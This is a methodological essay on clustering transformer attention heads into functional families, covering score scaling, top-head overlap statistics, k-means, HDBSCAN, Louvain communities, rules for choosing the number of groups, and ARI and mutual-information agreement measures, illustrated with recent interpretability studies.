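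Some scoring methods add a large shared component to every head's score. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, studied four video transformers with 384 heads each. In each of 3,000 trials they ablated a random quarter of the heads, and they scored each head by the average loss of accuracy over the trials that ablated it. Every score therefore includes the damage from ablating about 95 other heads. If ablating a random quarter lowers accuracy by 10 points, every head scores somewhere near 10, and any two heads' raw profiles over several tasks would have a cosine close to 1. Yang and colleagues rank the heads instead, which avoids the problem.

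Direct comparisons of attention patterns can have the same weakness. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) flattens each head's attention matrix into a vector and takes the cosine between heads, averaged over prompts. Many heads give most of their attention to the first token. If two heads each put 90 per cent there and the other 10 per cent on a single word, but a different word for each head, the cosine for that position is 0.99, even though those words may be all that distinguishes the heads' functions.

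Subtracting each head's mean removes general importance but can magnify noise. A head with scores of 0.002, 0.001 and 0.003 does almost nothing, yet Pearson correlation gives its small variations the same weight as those of a head a hundred times stronger. Very weak heads are common. Tan and colleagues classed 407 of one model's 448 heads as replaceable because their average effect on retrieval was below 0.005, on a scale where 1 means that corrupting the head destroys the ability. If most of those heads' profiles were noise, clusters based on Pearson correlation would mainly reflect that noise.

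However, a small score can be repeatable. When Tan and colleagues ranked all the heads using six prompts, the ranking correlated at 0.92 with their ranking from 32 prompts. A profile that changes between two halves of the prompts is therefore a better reason to exclude a head than low scores are.

### Scaling within a role and within a head

Scaling within a role means adjusting one row of the matrix at a time. If ablating a head can lower the mathematics score by 80 points but never lowers the grammar score by more than 5, unscaled Euclidean distance will depend almost entirely on mathematics. The usual remedy is to subtract the row's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Tan and colleagues instead rescale each capability so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest 1. A single extreme head can then determine the scale. If one head scores 0.50 and no other exceeds 0.05, all the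 others fall in the bottom tenth of the range.

Dividing each row by its standard deviation gives every role equal weight, including a role on which no head has any real effect, so the noise in that row counts as much as real differences in other rows. If ablating almost any head harms mathematics more than grammar, almost all the profiles are higher at mathematics and correlate with one another. Subtracting each row's mean removes this shared pattern, so each score shows how a head differs from the average head on that role.

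Scaling within a head adjusts one column at a time, for example by dividing a profile by its length or subtracting its mean. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CASS*, do this to combine several fine-tuned versions of a model into one. They measure $A_{h,t}$, the average size of head $h$'s output on task $t$, and convert it into a selectivity score using the head's mean over all the tasks, $\mu_h$:

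$$S_{h,t} = \frac{A_{h,t} - \mu_h}{\mu_h + \epsilon}$$

This is sensible, because heads that are active on every task would otherwise fill every list of important heads. But the division favours weak heads. A head with outputs of 0.36, 0.30 and 0.24 has a top selectivity of 0.2, while one with outputs of 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001 reaches 0.5. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A larger value, about the size of the measurement error, would also lower the selectivity of weak heads.

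### How subtracting a mean makes roles look opposed

Subtracting each head's mean has another side effect, which affects the roles. Suppose $R$ roles are unrelated, so that their scores $X_1, \dots, X_R$ are uncorrelated across heads, and each has variance $\sigma^2$. Let $Y_r = X_r - \bar{X}$, where $\bar{X}$ is the head's mean over the roles. The mean has variance $\sigma^2/R$, and its covariance with each role is also $\sigma^2/R$. So for two different roles,

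$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y_r, Y_s) = 0 - \frac{\sigma^2}{R} - \frac{\sigma^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2}{R} = -\frac{\sigma^2}{R}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(Y_r) = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{R}\right),$$

and dividing the covariance by the variance gives

$$\operatorname{corr}(Y_r, Y_s) = -\frac{1}{R-1}.$$

The correlation is −0.5 with three roles and −0.14 with eight, so unrelated roles look opposed. The same happens when every pair of roles starts with the same positive correlation. Three roles that all correlate at 0.9 across heads would also end up at −0.5.

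Subtracting each head's mean score makes its adjusted scores add up to zero, so a head that is high on one role must be low on another. A head that serves all roles equally well is left with only noise around zero. Pearson correlation includes this subtraction, so clustering based on it can split heads into apparent specialists even when they differ most in overall importance.

Questionnaires that make people rank statements instead of rating them have the same problem. They produce what psychologists call ipsative scores, which have the same total for everyone. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* gives the same average correlation, −1/(k−1) for k scales, and adds that the scales' covariances with any outside measure must sum to zero.

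Both effects matter for the results of Li and colleagues, who studied coding, mathematics, following instructions and safety. For each task they took the 20 per cent of heads with the highest selectivity, and they found little overlap for many pairs of tasks. Two random lists of that size would share 20 per cent of their heads on average. With four tasks, however, the scaling alone makes the average correlation between tasks about −0.33, and normally distributed scores with that correlation would share only about 9 per cent. We should therefore expect low overlap even if the tasks are unrelated, or all equally related. Li and colleagues also found coding and mathematics heads mostly in deeper layers and safety heads more often in shallower ones. Because the covariances with depth sum to zero, selectivity must fall with depth for some tasks if it rises with depth for others.

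Measuring each head's activity relative to its mean over tasks pushes the correlations between tasks below zero, which makes the moderate overlap found between coding and mathematics more convincing. This effect weakens as the number of tasks grows. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) also measures activity this way, but it uses 22 tasks, so the expected correlation is only −0.05.

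Subtracting each role's mean over heads similarly makes the sum of the products between all pairs of profiles negative, so if some heads look alike, others must look opposed. Brain-imaging researchers argued for years over a closely related step, removing the average signal of the whole brain from every location. In 2009 Kevin Murphy and colleagues showed that this step forces negative correlations to appear, and advised against it. Michael Fox and colleagues confirmed the mathematics but found the step useful. In a later joint paper, *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* (2017), Murphy and Fox agree that the step forces the correlations to average zero but does not determine which regions look opposed or whether the same ones do so in different people. Gotts, Saad and colleagues (2013), in *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons*, add that the step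 changes which pairs of regions correlate most strongly, so adding a constant back cannot undo the effect.

It makes sense to cluster attention heads both with and without the subtraction. Families that appear only after the subtraction may still be real, since Murphy and Fox point out that a large shared signal can hide genuine differences. But the analyst should then compare those families with artificial scores scaled in the same way, and check whether the same roles separate in other models.

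### Ranks, thresholds and signs

Ranking heads within a role limits the influence of extreme scores, but it spaces all heads evenly, so the gap between the two strongest heads counts the same as the gap between the 500th and 501st. Ranking also cannot correct scores that are too high across a whole layer. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) scored heads by how much their output differed between two kinds of prompt. In Gemma 3 27B, scores in the first layer were about 100 times those elsewhere, so its heads dominated the ranking, even though the directions they wrote for the two tasks had a cosine near zero. Scaling scores within each layer would have reduced the problem.

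A threshold turns each head's score into a yes-or-no label. Tan and colleagues call a head critical if its effect is at least 0.01 and replaceable if it is below 0.005. Only 12 of the 448 heads fall between these values, so moving the threshold within that range would change few labels. If the scores were spread more smoothly, a threshold could create a boundary that isn't in the data. Lists of top heads can still be more stable than full rankings. When Tan and colleagues changed the length of the text, individual ranks drifted but the top 32 heads stayed largely the same.

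The sign of a score also matters, because ablating some heads improves performance. In one of the video models, V-JEPA 2, ablating the lowest-ranked quarter of the heads raised action-recognition accuracy by 12.9 points. Tan and colleagues apply their threshold to the absolute value, so a head that hinders retrieval could count as critical for it. That is reasonable for finding heads that affect a task, but misleading for grouping heads that help with it. The sign also matters when converting correlations to distances. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses $1-r$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between attention profiles. This puts opposite heads at a distance of 2 and unrelated heads at 1. Using $1-|r|$ would put opposite heads at a distance of 0, and so in the same family.

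### Overlap between lists of top heads

Many studies compare roles by listing the $K$ highest-scoring heads for each and counting how many heads are on both lists. If the model has $N$ heads and the lists are random, each head on the first list has a chance of $K/N$ of being on the second, so the expected overlap is

$$K \times \frac{K}{N} = \frac{K^2}{N}.$$

Researchers often report the Jaccard index instead, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number that appear on at least one list. By chance, it would be about $K/(2N-K)$. Neither measure uses the order within the lists or any head outside them.

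Yang and colleagues compared the top 96 of 384 heads for two video tasks, recognising actions and recognising activities that involve musical instruments (the "object task"). Two random sets of 96 heads would share 96²/384 = 24 on average. The table also gives the Spearman correlation over all heads and the percentage points of accuracy lost on each task after ablating the top 96 heads for actions.

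| Model | Shared heads | Spearman | Loss on actions | Loss on objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 57 | 0.61 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 51 | 0.43 | 27.9 | 26.6 |
| VideoMAE | 46 | 0.43 | 25.7 | 51.6 |
| VideoMAE V2 | 34 | 0.17 | 23.9 | 11.1 |

The number of heads shared by two random lists of this size has a standard deviation of about 3.7, so even an overlap of 34 is 2.7 standard deviations above chance, and an overlap of 57 is 9 above. In VideoMAE, ablating the heads chosen for actions did twice as much damage to the object task.

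The Jaccard index expected by chance depends on which heads could have been on the lists. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares the top 16 heads for different copying prompts in versions of Pythia 410M. It excludes "sink" heads, which concentrate their attention on a token that carries little information, and counts only the remaining heads in $N$. The index expected by chance is then between 0.03 and 0.07. Using all 384 heads would have given 0.02 and made any overlap look larger relative to chance.

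Dividing the overlap by its chance value can mislead when models differ in size. Pandey compared the heads involved in agreeing with a user's false belief with those involved in judging whether a statement is true, setting $K$ to roughly the square root of $N$ so that the overlap expected by chance was always about one head. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, which is 12 times chance. In Llama 3.1 70B, 57 of the top 72 were the same, which is a smaller fraction but 56 times chance. Pandey therefore reports the fraction as well.

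Different measures can also agree. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the Jaccard index, Spearman's rank correlation and Kendall's τ, which compares the number of pairs of heads that two rankings put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. By all three measures, task-recognition heads and induction heads were the most similar pair of head types in every model tested.

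### What a shared core does to separate families

Almost any two tasks share some heads, so their overlap easily exceeds chance. Pandey found that even unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment and identifying a topic, overlapped at 4 to 7 times chance. The overlap between unrelated tasks is therefore a better baseline than the overlap between random lists. In Gemma 2 2B, replacing the true-or-false judgement with a task that didn't involve judging correctness cut the overlap from 13 heads to 5, or 4.6 times chance. By this standard, the 13 shared heads are evidence of a common function, while the remaining 5 could be heads the model uses for nearly everything.

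Such a shared core can be large. *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* (2026) found about 30 heads in the top 5 per cent on all four of its text-and-image tasks. In a model with 1,000 heads, four random lists, each containing 5 per cent of the heads, would have 0.006 heads in common on average.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared lists of the most important components for six tasks in five models. With one scoring method, the lists for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The lists from two scoring methods applied to the same task had an index of only 0.23, so the choice of method changed the list more than the choice of task did. Much of the overlap comes from multi-layer perceptrons, which they included along with attention heads. They examined the shared core closely in Llama 3.2 3B, where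 it contained only a few heads, and these had general-purpose roles.

A shared core undermines the claim that heads form separate families, because the "mathematics family" and the "coding family" may be largely the same heads under two names. If the analyst leaves general importance in the profiles, the clustering may only separate strong heads from weak ones. If the analyst removes it, the clustering divides the core heads by slight preferences, as it would divide A and B. Li and Subramani suggest a better approach. For each pair of tasks, they separate the shared components from those found for only one task. Applied to heads, this would make the core its own group, and the claim of separate families would rest on the heads outside it.

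### Similar inputs and similar effects

Even a perfect measure of similarity compares only what the scores record. Pandey found that agreeing with opinions, where there is no correct answer, involved many of the same heads as judging facts. But the directions those heads wrote into the residual stream for the two tasks were almost at right angles, with absolute cosines below 0.14. The scores could not show this difference because they recorded only how much each head wrote, not in which direction.

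Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether units that respond to similar inputs also have similar effects. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 that reached 80 per cent accuracy. For every pair of units in a layer they calculated four kinds of similarity:

- whether the units' activity rises and falls together across images (upstream);
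- whether the units are sensitive to the same pixels (upstream);
- whether changing the units moves the network's outputs in the same way (downstream);
- whether one unit's effect on the error depends on the other's activity (downstream).

They used each measure both raw and normalised, which made eight versions, and grouped the units separately with each.

They had expected the eight groupings to be broadly consistent. The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another, as did the downstream measures, but the two kinds showed little agreement with each other. Normalising made little difference overall, though it mattered more for the downstream measures when training strongly penalised large weights. All the measures used absolute values, so units with opposite effects still counted as similar. Opposite signs therefore cannot explain the disagreement.

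The gap also appeared in 500 untrained networks, and training narrowed it only slightly, so it does not show that the networks learned two competing sets of modules. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was also present before training, so agreement between two measures is not by itself evidence of learned structure. The upstream measures came to agree only through training.

These were tiny networks without attention, so the size of the gap may not carry over to language models, but the distinction does. In the "Mary" example, the heads that promote the name and those that suppress it attend to similar tokens but have opposite effects. Clustering attention patterns therefore finds heads that attend to similar tokens, and claiming that they also share an effect requires a separate clustering of causal scores.

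## Grouping the heads and choosing the number of groups

Once the distance between every pair of heads is known, an algorithm can sort the heads into groups. The table lists four common algorithms. They tend to find groups of different shapes, and only some can leave a head ungrouped or return no division at all.

| Algorithm | What the analyst sets | Groups it favours | Can it leave a head out? | Can it return one group? |
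|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | The number of groups, k | Compact, roughly round, similar in spread | No | Only if k = 1 |
| Hierarchical clustering | The linkage and where to cut the tree | Depends on the linkage | Only as a group of one | Yes, with a high enough cut |
| HDBSCAN | The smallest allowed group and how many neighbours to count | Dense regions of any shape | Yes | Usually only if the analyst allows it |
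| Louvain | A network of heads and a resolution | Heads with more links among themselves than chance predicts | Only a head with no links | Yes, but rarely |

### k-means and trees

k-means starts with k provisional centres, often at random positions. It assigns each head to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average profile of its heads, and repeats both steps until no head changes group. This reduces the inertia, the total squared distance from the heads to their centres:

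$$I_k = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \sum_{h \in c} \lVert x_h - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

Here $x_h$ is the profile of head $h$ and $\mu_c$ is the centre of group $c$. Different starting positions can lead to different groups, so analysts usually run the algorithm many times and keep the result with the lowest inertia. That result can still split a large, diffuse group in two and merge a small, distinct one with its neighbour, if this lowers the inertia more than separating the small group would.

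Hierarchical clustering usually starts with every head as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one remains. The merges form a tree, in which the height of each merge is the distance between the two groups. The linkage is the rule for measuring that distance. Single linkage uses the closest pair of heads, so it can join a long chain of neighbours into one group. Complete linkage uses the most distant pair and tends to produce compact groups of similar width. Average linkage uses the mean over all pairs. Ward's linkage uses the increase in inertia that the merge would cause, so its groups resemble those of k-means.

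The analyst then cuts the tree at some height, and every branch below the cut becomes a group. Of the two invented six-head models from the first section, model A has heads at equal intervals and model B has heads in two tight trios. With single linkage and Euclidean distance, every merge in model A happens at a height of 0.23, so no cut produces two groups. In model B the trios form at 0.03 and join at 1.02, so any cut between those heights separates them. An analyst who asks the software for two groups instead of choosing a height loses this distinction.

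*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* clusters the 20 heads of Llama 3.1 70B whose outputs best matched human brain recordings during a pattern-completion task. Each head's profile records where it attended in sequences such as AAABAAA. The paper uses average linkage with a distance of $1-r$ and cuts the tree at 0.50, so two groups merge only if their members' profiles correlate at 0.5 or more on average. This gave groups of seven, nine and four heads. The seven attended mainly to repeated symbols, the nine to the symbol that appeared only once, and the last four resembled both.

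Clustering the top 20 heads in each of 17 models gave from 3 to 13 groups per model. When 20 heads are split into 13 groups, at least six groups contain a single head. The researchers also compared every head with the average profile of the nine "novelty" heads. About 47 per cent of all heads matched it, compared with 44 per cent of the top 20, so the profile is common throughout these models and does not distinguish the brain-like heads.

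### Dense regions

HDBSCAN looks for regions where heads lie close together, with sparser regions between them. It first finds each head's core distance, which is the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour, and then replaces the distance between heads $g$ and $h$ with

$$d^*(g,h) = \max\{\text{core}(g),\ \text{core}(h),\ d(g,h)\}.$$

This moves isolated heads further from everything else. HDBSCAN then builds a single-linkage tree from the new distances and follows it down from the top. If a branch splits into two parts that both reach the minimum size, they count as new groups. If one part is too small, its heads simply drop out. Each group gets a stability score,

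$$\sum_{h \in c} \left(\frac{1}{d_{\text{leave}}(h)} - \frac{1}{d_{\text{form}}(c)}\right),$$

where $d_{\text{form}}$ is the distance at which the group separates from the rest and $d_{\text{leave}}$ is the distance at which the head drops out or the group splits. The algorithm keeps the set of non-overlapping groups with the highest total stability and labels the remaining heads as noise. It can label every head as noise, which is a useful result if the profiles contain no dense regions.

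Published uses of HDBSCAN on attention heads often group something other than the heads. In *DeAR*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to phrases describing what the heads of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, respond to. It found 12 groups of phrases without a preset number, of which the researchers kept five: colour, shape, texture, object and location. They then classified each head by how widely its phrases spread over these concepts, and called heads with an intermediate spread "mixed". The boundaries between their types of head are therefore thresholds on a continuous score rather than gaps found by HDBSCAN, which never compared the heads.

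In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) used HDBSCAN to cluster about 110,000 attention patterns per head in three code-writing models, treating each head separately. Most heads in the smallest model produced only a few kinds of pattern, but some heads in the larger models produced many, which a single role profile would average together. Before clustering, the researchers used UMAP to compress each pattern's description from 512 numbers to 8. UMAP tends to keep close neighbours together but can distort larger distances and densities, so gaps in its output are weak evidence of gaps in the original data. A matrix with 20 roles and 1,000 heads is small enough to cluster without compressing it first.

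### Scores for choosing k

The elbow rule plots inertia against k and picks the point after which adding groups lowers it only slightly. The analyst usually judges this by eye. The silhouette gives each head a score based on $a(h)$, its mean distance to the other heads in its group, and $b(h)$, its mean distance to the heads in the nearest other group:

$$s(h) = \frac{b(h)-a(h)}{\max\{a(h),\,b(h)\}}$$

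A score near 1 means the head is much closer to its own group than to any other, 0 means it lies on a boundary, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. A head alone in its group gets 0 by convention. The analyst picks the number of groups, k, with the highest mean score over all heads.

The Davies–Bouldin index compares the spread of the groups with the distances between them. If $u_c$ is the mean distance from the heads in group $c$ to their centre $\mu_c$, and $\lVert \mu_c - \mu_{c'} \rVert$ is the distance between the centres of groups $c$ and $c'$, then

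$$DB = \operatorname{mean}_{c}\left[\,\max_{c' \neq c}\ \frac{u_c + u_{c'}}{\lVert \mu_c - \mu_{c'} \rVert}\right],$$

and lower values are better. The table gives all three scores for the invented models, using the k-means groups with the lowest inertia.

| | Inertia, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Silhouette, k = 2 | k = 3 | Davies–Bouldin, k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.896 | 0.205 | 0.077 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
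| Model B | 1.736 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

All three rules pick two groups for both models, although model A has no gap. None of the rules can pick a single group, because the silhouette and the Davies–Bouldin index are undefined for one group and the elbow rule needs a point on each side of the bend. The rules help an analyst choose between two groups and five, but the analyst needs a separate test against data without groups to tell whether the heads divide at all.

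All three scores also favor compact groups, so a long, curved group can score poorly even if HDBSCAN identified it correctly. Each score also depends on the distances used, so a silhouette of 0.6 with cosine distance is not necessarily better than 0.5 with Euclidean distance.

### Two groups or three in a protein model

The rules can disagree on real data. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied ESM-C, a transformer that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids and fills in missing ones. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice with small differences, and the model can use one copy to complete the other. The researchers searched five times, on different samples of proteins, for the components that matter most for this task, and kept the 102 of 648 heads that appeared in at least four searches.

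The researchers had already inspected the heads' attention by eye and seen three kinds of behaviour. Some heads attend a fixed number of positions away, some favour particular amino acids, and induction heads attend to the matching position in the other copy. They then defined nine features, including a score for each behaviour, scaled each feature to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and ran k-means with k from 2 to 10.

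The elbow was at three groups, but the silhouette score was highest at two and similar at three. Pomerants and colleagues chose three because using two groups tended to merge the fixed-position heads with the amino-acid heads. The table gives each group's average unscaled values for four features.

| Group | Heads | Fixed position | Amino-acid bias | Induction | Focus on repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
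| Fixed-position | 62 | 0.987 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.051 |
| Amino-acid | 28 | 0.751 | 0.083 | 0.041 | 0.084 |
| Induction | 12 | 0.696 | 0.040 | 0.493 | 0.857 |

The induction heads stand out clearly. The other two groups have similar average scores for induction and repeat focus, which may be why the silhouette score is higher when they are merged. Some heads also fit their group poorly, because k-means assigns every head to a group. One amino-acid head, for example, has a repeat-focus score of 1.238, well above the induction group's average.

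Three groups describe these heads reasonably well, but they are weak evidence that the model has exactly three families. The researchers had seen three behaviours and built features to measure them. When the rules for choosing the number of groups disagreed, they chose the grouping that was easier to interpret. Every feature differed significantly between the groups, but k-means separates heads on those same features, so significant differences would be likely even if the heads formed a continuous spread.

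Better support comes from a second protein model, ESM-3, where both rules picked three groups. The groups contained 99, 43 and 7 of the 149 heads the researchers kept from 1,152. But the features and task were the same as for the first model, so the agreement cannot show whether other features would reveal the same families.

### Communities in a network of heads

Louvain works on a network, in which the heads are points and weighted links join some of them. Its aim is a high modularity Q:

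$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(w_{ij} - \frac{D_i D_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between heads $i$ and $j$, $D_i$ is the total weight of head $i$'s links, and $m$ is the total weight in the network. $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if both heads are in the same community and 0 otherwise. Q is therefore the share of link weight inside communities minus the share expected if heads kept their totals but linked at random. If two triangles of heads are joined by one link and each triangle is a community, six of the seven links are internal, a share of 0.857. The expected share is 0.5, so Q is 0.357. Putting all six heads in one community gives a Q of 0.

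Louvain starts with every head in its own community. It takes the heads in a random order and moves each one to the neighbouring community that raises Q most. When no move helps, it treats each community as a single point and repeats the process. It returns one community for a connected network only if it finds no division with a positive Q, which is rare unless almost every head links to every other.

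Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, applied Louvain to the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The links come from the model's weights alone, without any prompts or tasks. For each pair of heads in different layers, Wang measured how well the directions that the earlier head writes to match those that the later head reads from:

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

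$W$ is the earlier head's writing matrix, $R$ is the later head's reading matrix, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each pair has three couplings, because the later head can use what it reads in its queries, keys or values.

If the heads read and wrote in random directions, $C^2$ would average 1/768, since GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. But 47 per cent of the couplings were at least two standard deviations above that level, too many to pick out special connections. Wang therefore compared each coupling with others of the same type between heads the same number of layers apart:

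$$z = \frac{C - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation from the median. Wang kept the couplings that stood out, using a procedure meant to limit false positives to 5 per cent of those kept, which left 1,051 of the 28,512 couplings. Two heads share a link if at least one of their three couplings survived, and the link's weight is the number that survived. There are 717 links among 133 heads, and the other 11 heads have none, so they belong to no community. The grouping ignores the direction of communication. Using the mean and standard deviation instead of the median and MAD would have removed 61 per cent of the surviving couplings.

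Louvain divided the 133 heads into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with Q = 0.283. If heads in different communities have similar numbers of links, about 21 per cent of the link weight would fall inside communities by chance. Adding Q gives an actual share of about 50 per cent, so about half of the link weight still runs between communities.

Wang repeated the partition with nine other random seeds. Nine of the ten partitions had five communities and one had six, with Q between 0.264 and 0.285. The nine new partitions agreed with the first at a mean adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.84 and a minimum of 0.67. An ARI of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 is the level expected by chance. The network was the same in every run, so the community assigned to some heads evidently depends on the seed. The highest Q was slightly above that of the published partition, so the published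 one is not the best division of this network by this measure.

All five known induction heads were in the same community in every seed. In the published partition, this community has 30 heads, including the previous-token head most strongly linked to the induction heads' keys. Two of the model's three known name-mover heads, which promote "Mary" in the example about John and Mary, were also in the induction heads' community in every seed, while the third never was.

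A link in these communities means that one head can pass information to another. Heads that work in sequence often do different things, so the communities are not functional families in the sense of heads with similar role profiles. In model B, the previous-token heads and the induction heads form opposite groups, but in Wang's network they share a community. To find families of similar heads with Louvain, an analyst would instead link heads with similar profiles, and would have to decide how similar they must be and how to handle negative correlations.

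Wang tested the 30-head community by replacing its heads' outputs with their averages. This removed 94.7 per cent of the model's ability to copy from repeated random text, compared with a median of 1.9 per cent for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Replacing the outputs of the five induction heads alone removed 60.8 per cent, so the community includes other heads that matter for copying. Wang chose this community because its function was already known, and did not run the test on the other four, which might have no clear function. In Pythia 2.8B, the corresponding community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so the label "induction family" would be uninformative about most of its members.

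### Heads with scores near zero

In most role-by-head matrices, many heads score close to zero on every role. Researchers often drop these heads before clustering, and Pomerants and colleagues set aside 546 of 648. The resulting families describe only the heads that matter for the chosen tasks.

Dropping heads can also create apparent families. Suppose heads' scores for two roles are unrelated, and the analyst keeps only heads in the top 10 per cent for at least one role. That leaves 19 per cent of all heads, including the 1 per cent that are in the top 10 per cent for both. So 18 of every 19 remaining heads look like specialists in one role, and a plot of the two scores shows two groups because the analyst removed the heads that would have filled the space between them. Excluding heads because their profiles aren't repeatable, rather than because their scores are low, can have a milder form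 of the same effect, since low-scoring heads usually have the least repeatable profiles.

If the analyst keeps every head and clusters unscaled scores by Euclidean distance, the weak heads form a tight clump near zero. This clump can dominate the mean silhouette. If the 407 replaceable heads in Tan and colleagues' study had silhouettes of 0.95 and the other 41 had silhouettes of 0.1, the mean would still be 0.87, and almost all of it would come from heads that do very little. The analyst should therefore also report the silhouette of the stronger heads alone.

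With Pearson correlation or cosine, the weak heads' noise spreads them out as widely as the strong heads. Splitting a group into parts of $n_1$ and $n_2$ heads lowers inertia by

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,D^2,$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two centres. Separating a family of 7 from 600 noisy heads therefore saves about $6.9D^2$, while cutting the 600 in half saves $150D^2$. Unless the family is nearly five times as far from the noisy heads as their two halves are from each other, k-means with two groups will divide the noise instead.

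A third option is to leave weak heads out of the families. HDBSCAN can label scattered heads as noise, although with unscaled scores it may make the clump near zero its largest group. The best label for that group is "no measured role", since its heads may well do something the battery did not test. Forcing every head into a family hides this possibility. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a prompt in which a language model must group heads and other components by shared function and assign every component to a cluster.

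### What to fix before clustering

Three similarity measures, three linkages and nine values of k give 81 groupings of the same matrix. An analyst who looks at all of them will probably find one that matches the expected families.

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) is a careful study that still involves such choices. Xu linked heads that tended to attend to the same inputs, then tried dividing the resulting network into 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 groups. Xu kept the division that best matched the heads' known labels, which had 6, 8, 10 or 12 groups depending on the model and the text. To choose one group to test, Xu used a score that combined the group's size, its separation from other heads and how uniform its known labels were. In one case, six of the nine selected heads had no known label.

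The agreement with known labels is biased upwards because it is the best of several attempts. Xu measured a similar bias in a related analysis, which divided the inputs into four sets and took the best agreement in any of them. When the division was random, the best ARI averaged 0.085, compared with 0.191 for the real division. Xu also tested the selected groups by ablation, which does not rely on the labels.

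Before clustering, the analyst should write down:

- which heads to include, and the reliability or score they must reach;
- the scaling and distance measure;
- the algorithm and its settings, such as the linkage, the smallest group or the resolution;
- the values of k to try, the rule for choosing among them, and what to do if two rules disagree;
- the number of random starts, and which result to report;
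- how to treat ungrouped heads and groups of one.

An analyst who is unsure which settings to use can try several on half of the prompts, choose among them, and then run the clustering once on scores from the other half. The analyst should name the groups last. For ESM-C, a rule set in advance could have required reporting both the two-group and the three-group results whenever the elbow and the silhouette disagreed. Readers would then have seen that the induction heads separate clearly, while the boundary between the other two groups depends on which criterion is used to choose the number of groups.

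## Measuring agreement between two groupings

A clustering of heads is more credible if it resembles a second grouping of the same heads made in another way. Researchers usually measure the resemblance with one number, such as the adjusted Rand index (ARI) or adjusted mutual information (AMI). That number can be close to 1 even when the groupings divide the important heads in completely different ways, because most heads do little on the chosen tasks and both groupings put those heads together.

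### Counting pairs of heads

Group names are arbitrary, so family 1 in one grouping may be family 3 in another. The Rand index avoids this problem by asking, for each pair of heads, whether the two groupings agree on putting them together. It starts from a table of shared memberships, in which $n_{ij}$ is the number of heads in group $i$ of the first grouping and group $j$ of the second. The row totals $a_i$ and column totals $b_j$ are the group sizes. For $N$ heads, four counts of pairs follow from the table:

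$$M=\binom{N}{2}, \quad S_1=\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}, \quad S_2=\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}, \quad S_{12}=\sum_{i,j}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}$$

$M$ counts all pairs, $S_1$ those together in the first grouping, $S_2$ those together in the second, and $S_{12}$ those together in both. That leaves $M-S_1-S_2+S_{12}$ pairs apart in both. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which the groupings agree:

$$R=\frac{M-S_1-S_2+2S_{12}}{M}$$

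With several groups, both groupings place most pairs of heads in different groups, whatever the heads do. Warrens and van der Hoef (2022), in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices*, explain that the Rand index therefore tends to fall between 0.7 and 1, even for groupings with little in common.

The ARI corrects for this. Suppose the groups in the second grouping keep their sizes but the heads are shuffled among them at random. Any given pair then lands in the same group with probability $S_2/M$, so of the $S_1$ pairs together in the first grouping, $S_1S_2/M$ will be together in both on average. The other terms in $R$ don't change. The correction subtracts the expected value $E[R]$ from $R$ and divides by the largest possible gain over chance, $1-E[R]$, which gives

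$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S_{12}-S_1S_2/M}{\tfrac12(S_1+S_2)-S_1S_2/M}.$$

Identical groupings score 1, and shuffled ones score 0 on average. *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017) notes that a negative score means two groupings are less similar than expected by chance.

### Shared information and matched groups

Mutual information measures how much knowing a head's group in one grouping reduces the uncertainty about its group in the other:

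$$I=\sum_{i,j}\frac{n_{ij}}{N}\ln\frac{N\,n_{ij}}{a_i b_j}, \qquad H_1=-\sum_i\frac{a_i}{N}\ln\frac{a_i}{N}$$

$H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies, or uncertainties, of the first and second groupings. Normalised mutual information (NMI) usually divides the mutual information $I$ by the average of $H_1$ and $H_2$, so that identical groupings score 1. But random groupings score above 0, and their score rises with the number of groups. Two random divisions of 20 heads have an average NMI of 0.22 with four groups of five, and 0.71 with ten groups of two.

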